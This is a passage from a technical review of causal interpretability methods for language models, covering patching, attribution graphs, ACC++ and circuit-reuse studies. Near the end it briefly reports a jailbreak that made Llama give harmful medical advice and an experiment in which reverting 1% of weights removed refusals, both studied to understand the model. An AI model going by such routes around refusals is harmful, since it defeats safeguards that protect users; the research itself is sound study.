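Ablating more heads can have a smaller effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by about 4.7. This means that, with the circuit ablated, the remaining heads on balance pushed the output away from the right answer.

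Since nobody can test every set of heads, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues built JuntaLearner, a program that learns which sets are worth testing. It patches randomly drawn sets, becomes more likely to draw heads from the most effective sets again, and moves from large sets to small ones. They tried it on five tasks in each of three models. Starting with large sets gave better circuits than testing single heads throughout, which suggests that interactions between heads matter in practice.

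When the program held every eligible later head fixed, its circuits scored worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, they were more specific to their tasks but worse on the other two measures. These results are at most weak evidence against Halpern's definition, because the final tests let all the other heads change in response, as the but-for test does.

These scores are averages over many prompts, but researchers can also look for a backup on a single prompt. They ablate a head, record which later components change, then repeat the ablation with those components held at their original values. They can do this without knowing what the components do in general, though that knowledge helps them choose where to look.

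### Causes that do not form a chain

Mueller's second warning is that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In another example from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because they ducked, and ducked because of the boulder, but they would also have survived without the boulder.

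The same can happen in a network. Suppose that "Austin" has a lead of 1 over "Houston" in the logits. An early head reduces the lead by 3, which triggers a later head that raises it by 3. Without the later head, the lead would be −2 and the model would write "Houston". The later head depends on the early one, but removing the early head leaves the lead at 1, because the later head then no longer adds its 3. The early head isn't an actual cause of "Austin" either, because removing it while holding the later head at +3 would only raise the lead to 4.

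Confirming each link between an early state and an output doesn't establish that the early state caused the output, so a researcher also has to test the early state's effect on the output directly. Mueller describes an exception, based on conditions that Halpern proposed. Confirming the links is enough if every path from the early state to the output goes through one intermediate state, and the early state can bring about every value of that intermediate state. The entire residual stream after a layer might be such a bottleneck, but single heads and neurons rarely are.

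Some states that have little effect on the output also belong in the explanation. In Pythia 70M, a small research model, Mueller revisited a circuit that predicts "4" after a numbered list from 1 to 3. The original circuit included a fourth-layer feature for continuing sequences but didn't show how the model had computed it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found first-layer features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. These earlier features explain how the model computed the fourth-layer feature, even where they have little measurable effect on the final answer.

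### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. To apply it to the "Austin" example, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt about Dallas and record its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as one that replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland". This is the corrupted run.
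3. Choose a metric, such as logit("Austin") − logit("Sacramento").
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, replace one activation with its value from the clean run, and let the later layers recompute.
5. Compare the metric across the three runs.

Suppose that the metric is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

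(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.5

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Here the patch closes half the gap, which is enough to change the preferred word from "Sacramento" to "Austin".

This direction of patching is called denoising. In noising, the researcher starts from the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted run. If that patch lowered the metric from 3 to 1, it would also cover half the gap, but the model would still prefer "Austin". A normalised effect alone therefore doesn't show whether the output changed.

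The two directions can also give different effects for the same component. Take the network with the backup head, and suppose that both heads contribute 0 on the corrupted prompt. Denoising A raises the total from 0 to 3. Noising A has no effect, because B takes over. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the two effects always differ by an interaction term, which measures how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

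noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

In this case, 0 = 3 + (−3). They found a negative interaction for one of GPT-2's real name movers as well.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. If the network needed a total of 5 to write "yes" and each head contributed 3, restoring one head wouldn't produce "yes", but removing one would change the answer. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, as Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda had advised.

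The disagreement tends to be smaller when the two prompts are more alike. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each method and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which one word changed between singular and plural. On the task with Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names and 0.509 when they made larger changes to the prompt. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15 on that task.

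### What to put in place of the original activation

Activation patching with a matched prompt gives a specific contrast, but when no suitable prompt is available, researchers use other kinds of ablation, such as setting an activation to zero. If a neuron has an activation of 12 on the prompt, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the difference between two logits, zeroing the neuron removes its contribution of 6 to that difference.

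| Replacement | Value inserted | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | 10, the neuron's average over many texts | −1 |
| Resampled ablation | 4, its value on another text chosen at random | −4 |

Each ablation result is correct for the comparison it makes. Zero ablation measures the effect of removing the neuron's activation entirely, while mean ablation measures the effect of the activation being higher than usual. The result of resampled ablation depends on which text supplies the replacement activation, so researchers often average over several texts.

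Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled in most cases, because zero may be an abnormal value for a component. Zero ablation makes more sense for features in a sparse autoencoder, which are inactive by default. An average can also be abnormal. In an example from Nanda, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which they never reach. Resampling uses values that do occur, but may combine them with a context in which they never would. Different ablations of the same neurons sometimes support conflicting explanations.

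Path patching is more selective. It changes what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's other connections unchanged. In the preemption example, a researcher could remove A's contribution to the total while B continues to receive A's original signal. B would stay at 0 and the output would become "no". Removing A while holding B fixed gives the same result, so path patching is one practical way to carry out the test in AC2.

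Exact patching requires a separate forward pass for each component, which is slow in a large model. A faster method estimates all the effects from gradients, which measure how much the metric would change in response to a very small change in each activation:

estimated change = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

A gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing a neuron can be wrong if the output doesn't change linearly with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's contribution to the output equals its activation up to 2 and then stays at 2. At an activation of 6, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of removing the neuron is also 0, but removing it would lower its contribution from 2 to 0. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over all activations from 0 to 6. The average is 1/3, and (0 − 6) × 1/3 gives the correct change of −2.

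Integrated gradients don't always work better than simple gradients in practice. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues removed the heads that each method ranked highest and measured how much performance the model lost. When each method ranked heads by signed effects, exact patching of single heads scored 0.64, simple gradients 0.56 and integrated gradients 0.51. Gradients are therefore useful for choosing candidates, but a claim about one output should rest on an exact intervention.

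### Neurons that are enough to produce an output

Another approach is to find a small set of neurons that is enough to keep the output the same while other things change. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *WASD* for single outputs of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They took candidate neurons from attribution graphs and made small edits to the prompt. They added neurons one at a time until fixing their activations kept the original output on at least 90% of the edited prompts, then dropped any unnecessary neurons.

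The resulting sets averaged 1.5 neurons when the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and fixing them preserved the output in 92% of edited prompts. On factual completions, the sets averaged 2.8 neurons and preserved the output in 93%. Fixing the ten neurons with the largest contributions in the attribution graph preserved it in only 31% of edited prompts for film reviews and 50% for factual completions.

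However, Yu and colleagues fixed each neuron at 6.5 times the highest activation it reached across the edited prompts, rather than at its activation on the original prompt. This shows that the neurons can force the output at extreme activations, but not that they caused it at their actual ones. In a related experiment, fixing neurons that the method had found using Chinese prompts made the model complete 89.4% of English prompts in Chinese, but this doesn't show that those neurons caused the model's original English completions.

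Sufficiency also depends on what else can vary. Fixing a neuron at its actual value while keeping the prompt the same always preserves the output, because the intervention changes nothing. The test is informative only when researchers hold the neuron at that value and vary the prompt, and the result then concerns a family of similar prompts as well as the original one.

### The subspace patching illusion

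Since many features are spread across neurons, researchers often patch one direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation alone. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that this can be misleading, because the patch may change the output as expected through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how. It receives a number x and computes:

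h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches the output through h₃. The first neuron carries x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always 0.

Suppose x is 1 in the original run and 5 in another, and a researcher patches the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂. The strength of that direction depends on the average of the two neurons, which is 0.5 in the original run and 2.5 in the other. The patch therefore adds 2 to each neuron, which gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, while h₃ stays at 1. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had changed x to 5.

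The patch used the information in h₁ to activate h₂, which never happens in a normal run. This makes it look as if the network reads x from the patched direction. A simple check is to patch each neuron separately. Patching h₁ alone does nothing because it isn't connected to the output, and patching h₂ alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Patching h₃ alone gives 5.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, both in the task with Mary and John and in factual recall. They also connected it to fact editing, because an edit may work the same way, by activating a pathway the model wasn't using.

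Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They argued that the illusions in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network shows why the dispute is hard to settle. One can describe h₁ and h₂ by their sum and difference. The sum then contributes x to the output, the difference contributes −x, and the two always cancel out. Changing the sum while holding the difference fixed changes the output, so the sum qualifies as an actual cause under AC2. But this patch doesn't show that the network normally computes its answer this way. A difference claim about a direction therefore depends on how the researcher divides up the activation. A content claim needs evidence that the direction plays the same role when nobody is intervening.

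### What an intervention on one prompt establishes

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models using Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. They illustrate the levels with refusals. If a classifier can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse, the activations are associated with refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses across a set of prompts, that is an effect of an intervention. An example of a counterfactual is that a model that complied with a particular harmful request would have refused it if a certain activation had been different.

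They hold that ordinary patching usually supports only claims at the second level, because it does not specify which other factors stay fixed. Greedy decoding and a full record of the run solve this problem for claims about activations, but not for claims about something like the model's intention to refuse.

Joshi and colleagues also warn against confusing sufficiency with necessity. If a patch produces a refusal, the change was sufficient in that setting, but other changes might have worked too. To show necessity, a researcher has to remove the component and see the original output change. This test can still miss an actual cause, such as head A in the preemption example, which caused "yes" without being necessary for it. A researcher who claims that such a head caused an output has to state which other components were held fixed.

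Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Typically, researchers used patching results to claim that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the circuit" for a behaviour. Someone who patches an activation on the Dallas prompt and gets "Sacramento" can say that this replacement changed this answer. Calling the component "the circuit for state capitals" also implies that it does the same on other prompts and that no other component could do its job, but the experiment tested neither.

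## Computation graphs traced for a single prompt

A patching experiment tests a state that the researcher has already chosen. The Dallas prompt involves far too many states to test one by one, and a list of the ones that matter wouldn't show how they combined to produce "Austin". Several methods therefore build a graph for a single prompt, in which the nodes are parts of the computation and the edges show how those parts affected one another.

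Attribution graphs trace information through the MLP blocks and take each head's attention as given. A newer method, ACC++, explains why heads attend where they do but does not trace the computation inside the MLP blocks. Both methods produce a graph for one prompt, though they rely on other prompts to different degrees.

### The replacement model

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at each text token, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active.

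The replacement model keeps the original attention heads and uses the features in place of the MLP blocks. It is an imperfect copy. For the 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next text token as the original on about 50% of a varied set of prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.)

A model that so often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

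- They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt, as a constant for each layer and position. These constants become error nodes in the graph.
- They freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights that each head gives to the positions it reads from. They also freeze the scaling factors in layer normalisation.

The local replacement model then has exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt. Its construction guarantees this match, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation agrees with the curve at that point but can diverge further away.

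### The Dallas graph

The graph has nodes for the prompt's text tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs. Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are frozen, each direct effect is linear:

edge weight = activation of the source × strength of its connection to the target

The strength of an edge is the sum of the effects along all direct routes from source to target, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

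In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both branches lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features, which suggests that the model used a direct association as well as the route through Texas.

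Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives these inputs:

Texas: 4 × 0.5 = 2.0

say a capital: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2

Dallas: 2 × 0.2 = 0.4

error: 0.4

The total is 4.0, so Texas supplies 50% of the input, and Dallas directly supplies only 10%. But Dallas also acts through Texas. If 80% of the Texas feature's own input comes from Dallas and 20% from errors, the total influence of Dallas is:

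0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

Ameisen and colleagues do this for the whole graph. They put the shares into a matrix P and add up paths of every length:

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

P contains the direct edges, P² the two-step paths, and so on. The shares depend on the size of each edge but not its sign, so a feature that worked against "Austin" can have as much influence as one that promoted it.

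The same calculation shows how much of the answer the graph leaves unexplained. In the invented example, errors supply 10% of the influence directly and another 10% through Texas, so the remaining 80% comes from the words of the prompt. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues give for a real sentence ending in "telephone", 61% came from the prompt.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose the threshold by hand, and changing it greatly alters the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at a loose setting, 55 at the default and 27 at a strict one.

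The researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes, again by hand. "Texas" in the Dallas graph is one of these supernodes, so a difference claim about "the Texas state" depends partly on which features they put in it.

### Testing an attribution graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it only suggests hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test these hypotheses by changing a supernode's activation in the original model to see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

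The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the separation of the pathways. The new last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for the 9 in 59 changed the answer to 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiment therefore supports the broad division into pathways better than it supports any detailed account of the arithmetic.

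These tests are less demanding than they may seem. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention frozen during the intervention, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph, and only the indirect effects are informative. They also often had to reverse or multiply an activation because setting it to zero changed too little, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. The results show that the features can affect the output, but are weaker evidence of how much they did so at their actual strength.

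A feature that passes the test with attention frozen can count as an actual cause under Halpern's definition, but the same change to the feature might have had a different effect if the attention patterns could also have changed.

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence each graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer. A claim about a long chain of features therefore needs more testing than one about neighbouring features.

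### Where attribution graphs fail

Frozen attention can hide the step that matters most. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model writes "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

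Errors can also interrupt a trace. In one example, a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled text, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

The graphs also include only active features, but an output may depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues identified such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works, but the researcher has to guess beforehand which prompts to compare.

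Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This measure is subjective, but it is a reason not to treat the published examples as typical.

### What an attribution graph takes from other prompts

The activations and attention patterns in an attribution graph come from one prompt, but its features come from a transcoder trained on a large body of text. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. A transcoder contains more general information about the model than a sparse autoencoder does, because it also learns what each feature adds to later layers, and the direction of that contribution is the same on every prompt. This information need not include any rule about which features accompany which kinds of answer.

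The labels come from other prompts too, and researchers can get them wrong even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature was for sums that end in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. A mistake like this makes the content claim false but doesn't affect the difference claim, because neither the edges nor the interventions use the labels.

Tracing a single prompt was easier than building a general map. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to list the connections between features that hold for every prompt. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games, because two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. Such connections don't affect the trace of a single prompt, because an inactive feature contributes nothing to the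 features it connects to.

### ACC++ and the causes of attention

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses why an attention head attends to one position rather than another, a question that attribution graphs leave open. Its method, ACC++, works on the original model and needs only one forward pass, without a transcoder, patching or a second prompt.

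A head reads from a source position s and writes to a destination position d. It first computes a score for each possible source:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω is the query-key matrix computed from the head's weights. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

The singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts:

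Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part pairs a direction u at the destination with a direction v at the source, and σ is the strength of the pair. The score rises if the residual streams at the two positions point along u and v. An earlier component can therefore influence the head by writing along one of these directions.

To explain why a head attended to a particular source, ACC++ proceeds as follows:

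1. Write the residual stream at the destination as the sum of what each earlier component added to it.
2. Split each component's contribution along the directions u. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributed to the attention weight.
4. Remove the candidates in order, largest first, and recalculate the attention weight each time. Stop when it falls below a threshold.
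5. Do the same at the source positions, using the directions v.

The removed candidates are the signals that explain the head's attention. To trace a whole output, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It applies these steps to each attention head it reaches, then moves back to the components that sent those signals.

Suppose a head can attend to ten positions and one of them is "Dallas". The first candidate adds 3 to the score for "Dallas", the second adds 1, and the third adds 5 to the score for every position. "Dallas" then has a score of 9 and the other positions have 5, which gives "Dallas" an attention weight of about 0.86. The third candidate adds the most, but it gets no credit because raising every score equally doesn't change the softmax output. Removing the first candidate lowers the score for "Dallas" to 6 and its attention weight to about 0.23.

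The threshold determines whether the search stops there. Franco and colleagues set it at k/d, where d is the number of positions available and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With ten positions and k = 2.5, the threshold is 0.25, so the first candidate alone explains why the head attended to "Dallas". With k = 1.5, the threshold is 0.15, and ACC++ would also remove the second candidate. A lower k therefore gives a larger graph.

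ACC++ keeps removing signals until attention falls, so it can find two signals that are each enough to keep the head's attention high. The single ablations that Mueller criticised would miss them. However, ACC++ ranks the candidates only once, at the start, so it may not find the smallest set, which the modified Halpern-Pearl definition requires.

The removals are calculations on recorded activations, so they show exactly what the attention weight would have been without certain signals, but not what the model would have written. Each link in a chain of such results can hold without the first signal affecting the output, as in the example of the boulder and the hiker. Franco and colleagues also altered some signals in the model on the task with Mary and John, and performance changed much more than when they altered random signals. This supports the method on average, but showing that a signal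 made a difference to one output would still require a second run of the model on that prompt.

### What ACC++ found

ACC++ graphs are much smaller than those of its predecessor, ACC, which looked for components and directions separately and used a linear approximation of attention. Franco and colleagues give these averages for the task with Mary and John:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
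|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia 160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

To find out what the signals mean, Franco and colleagues searched 10,000 texts for the places where each signal was strongest. One language model wrote a short description of each signal based on 40 of these places. Another then used the description to judge a mixture of 20 strong and 20 random examples. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones.

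By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is not very strict. The judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% respectively, when guessing would give 50%. The share of interpretable signals was lowest in the largest model, which is discouraging for applying the method to much larger ones.

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, which also answers "Austin". The graph included signals for the word "Dallas" and a signal for one thing containing another, which fits the phrase "the state containing Dallas". But ACC++ doesn't trace what led an MLP block to produce a signal. The fact-editing experiments suggest that recalling a fact depends largely on MLP blocks, so ACC++ may miss the step from Dallas to Texas.

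Franco and colleagues compared graphs for many prompts and found that a model can do the same task in different ways. In GPT-2 small, the graphs for the task with Mary and John fell into two clusters, depending on whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia 160M, they fell into smaller clusters, depending on the wording of the sentence.

The labels suggest a reason for the two clusters in GPT-2. In one prompt, Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives someone a basketball. A name mover head attends to "Kelly" because of signals that mark the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, those signals can't pick it out, so the same head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Knowing that this head usually copies the right name is therefore not enough to tell what caused it to do so on a given prompt.

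In the multilingual model mGPT, graphs for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. The heads were largely the same across languages, but some of the signals differed. Languages with more similar syntax (correlation 0.83) or a closer family relationship (0.88) had more similar graphs. Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive because there were only six pairs of languages.

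ACC++ needs very little general knowledge to build a graph. It gets the directions from the head's own weights, and it uses other prompts only for a rough idea of how large attention weights usually are, which Franco and colleagues used to choose the threshold. Researchers need a general map of features only to name the signals. A researcher who doesn't know what a direction represents can still make a difference claim about attention, such as that a certain component made a head attend to "Dallas" by writing along that direction.

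### Automatic labels and learned rankings

In 2025, Anthropic released public tools for generating attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Interpreting the graphs still takes a lot of work by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling of nodes.

Their graphs use the model's own MLP neurons, so they don't need a transcoder. Each neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that raises all five equally can therefore score highly without helping to explain why the model chose "Austin" over the other four.

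ADAG makes up for this with an attribution profile for each neuron, which measures how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. ADAG then groups neurons whose profiles are similar across a set of prompts, though the researchers still choose the number of groups.

To label a group, one language model proposes descriptions of it, and another uses each description to predict the group's profile. ADAG keeps the descriptions whose predictions correlate best with the real values. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on questions like the one about Dallas, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For what activates a group, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for human descriptions. For a group's effect on the output, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.81 and the human ones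 0.65. For what activates the "say Austin" group, the automatic description scored only 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the human one.

ADAG was also applied to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse to do, which led Llama to give harmful medical advice. ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for the advice, and changing them could steer the model. The jailbreak is closer to the cases that matter for safety than a question about capitals, but the groups come from a set of related prompts rather than a single conversation.

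ADAG's labels contain a small general map of the model's behaviour, because a label such as "promotes Austin" describes what a group does to the output across a set of prompts. A label based only on where a feature is active does not describe its effect on the output. A researcher who uses ADAG's label to explain one answer assumes that the group did on this prompt what it did on the others.

Matryoshka attribution relies on many prompts from the start. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use it to rank a model's parts by how much they help to preserve its behaviour on a task. It needs a set of paired prompts with different answers. At each step of training, it:

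1. picks a pair of prompts and a random number k
2. largely keeps the k highest-ranked parts as they are on the first prompt, and moves the others towards their values on the second
3. adjusts the ranking so that the model is more likely to give the first prompt's answer

Because k keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for circuits of every size. Each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones.

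Matryoshka attribution leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of such methods, with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next method. The score measures how much of the full model's logit difference the circuits reproduce, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A method whose circuits always matched the model exactly would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the model did. Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise this problem and add a measure of how often the right answer still scores higher than the alternative.

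They also used the method on weights, to find which changes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's later training made it refuse requests. Returning 1% of the weights to their earlier values was enough to remove refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. This is strong evidence about refusal in general, but it doesn't identify which of those weights, if any, caused a particular refusal.

### From one text token to a whole answer

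Each of these graphs explains the output at only one position. Suppose the model replies to the Dallas question with "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin." A graph for "Austin" may lead back to the word "Texas" in the reply and stop there, since that word is now part of the input. To explain why the model wrote "Texas", the researcher has to make a second graph.

Linking the two graphs in this way follows only one route from the earlier computation to the later one. When the model writes "Austin", its attention heads can read activations from every earlier position. A state that represented Texas while the model was reading the question could therefore have affected "Austin" by leading the model to write "Texas" first, or directly, through later heads that read the state itself.

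A researcher could separate these routes with three experiments:

- Replace the Texas state with a California state while the model reads the question, and let it write the whole reply. This measures the state's total effect.
- Make the same replacement but force the reply to begin "Dallas is in Texas". If the model now ends with "Sacramento", the state had an effect that didn't depend on the written word.
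- Leave the state alone and change the written word to "California". If the model now ends with "Sacramento", the written word can determine the answer.

The first experiment is harder to interpret if the program samples its text. Even with the same random draws, the new reply may soon differ from the old one in length and wording, so it may have no position that corresponds to "Austin" in the old reply. The second experiment avoids most of this problem by keeping the text the same, but it may combine a state and a text that would never normally occur together.

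Arora, Wu and colleagues give some evidence that influence from distant positions is common. They examined 128 neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asked which text tokens had contributed to the neurons' strongest activations. The eight preceding text tokens accounted for most of the contribution only in the first three layers. They also looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next text token. In the first layer, it was at an earlier position more than half of the time. Someone who studied only the final position before "Austin" could therefore miss much of the cause.

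Following every route soon becomes impractical, because an answer of 300 text tokens would need 300 graphs. Each graph also leaves some influence untraced, and the gaps compound when graphs are linked. If every graph traced 61% of the influence back to text, as in the "telephone" example, and all of that influence ran through words the model had written, three linked graphs would account for only about 23% of the influence (0.61³).

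A researcher can reduce the work by starting from the text token that set the answer's course, as Tan and colleagues did, and following only the strongest routes back. Ameisen and colleagues similarly expand the most influential nodes first within a single long prompt. The researcher would still have to test the first state's effect on the last word directly. Linking the graphs is safer when earlier computation can affect later computation only through the written text, for instance when an agent continues from a written summary after the program has deleted everything before it.

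## Studies of whether the same internal cause recurs across prompts

A graph for the Dallas prompt describes how a model produced "Austin" once. If similar prompts gave similar graphs, researchers could build a general map by collecting single cases. Several studies from 2026 test this by finding many circuits separately and comparing them. Whether the circuits look similar depends on the size of the parts being compared and on what varies between the prompts.

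### How often the same parts recur

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on each of six tasks. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. In four of the tasks, the models had to:

- add two-digit numbers
- evaluate logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
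- complete sentences like the one about Mary and John
- answer multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage

The other two tasks were an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

Li and Subramani paired each prompt with a similar one that had a different answer and scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the right answer. The highest-scoring 10% of parts formed the circuit for that prompt. They did this for components (234 to 1,188 per model) and for neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

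They also compared two attribution methods. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, while RelP uses a modified gradient that treats attention patterns and some other steps as fixed. Neither method patches the parts one by one, so each circuit is a hypothesis about what caused the answer.

The task circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. Reuse is the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over all the prompts:

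reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, S is the task circuit, and the bars give the number of parts in a set. Suppose three prompts have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. Only A appears in at least half of them, so the task circuit is {A} and reuse is 50%.

Li and Subramani then ablated the task circuits by setting their activations to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task. This gave them two further measures:

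- **Necessity** is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the task circuit than from ablating a random set of the same size, as a share of its original accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating the circuits of other tasks.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
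|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The same components recur across prompts but are barely specific to one task. Few neurons recur, but those that do are much more task-specific.

These figures depend on the threshold. If a component has to appear in every prompt's circuit to count, mean reuse under EAP-IG falls to 38.5%. Neuron reuse is effectively zero once a neuron has to appear in 85% of the circuits. The 4% reuse figure for neurons is still more than chance, because if each circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. But about 96% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit don't belong to the task circuit.

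A component can also recur across prompts without mattering much to the output. On logical expressions, the component circuits had high reuse but low necessity. However, four of the five models got only 57% to 72% of these two-choice questions right, so their accuracy had little room to fall before reaching the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why recurring components are weak evidence

In Gemma 2 2B, 26 of the 234 components are MLP blocks. The average EAP-IG circuit had 24 components, of which 20 to 24 were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Almost every circuit therefore included nearly all the MLP blocks in the model. Because the circuits for different tasks share most of these blocks, ablating one task's circuit damages another task about as much as the task it was found for.

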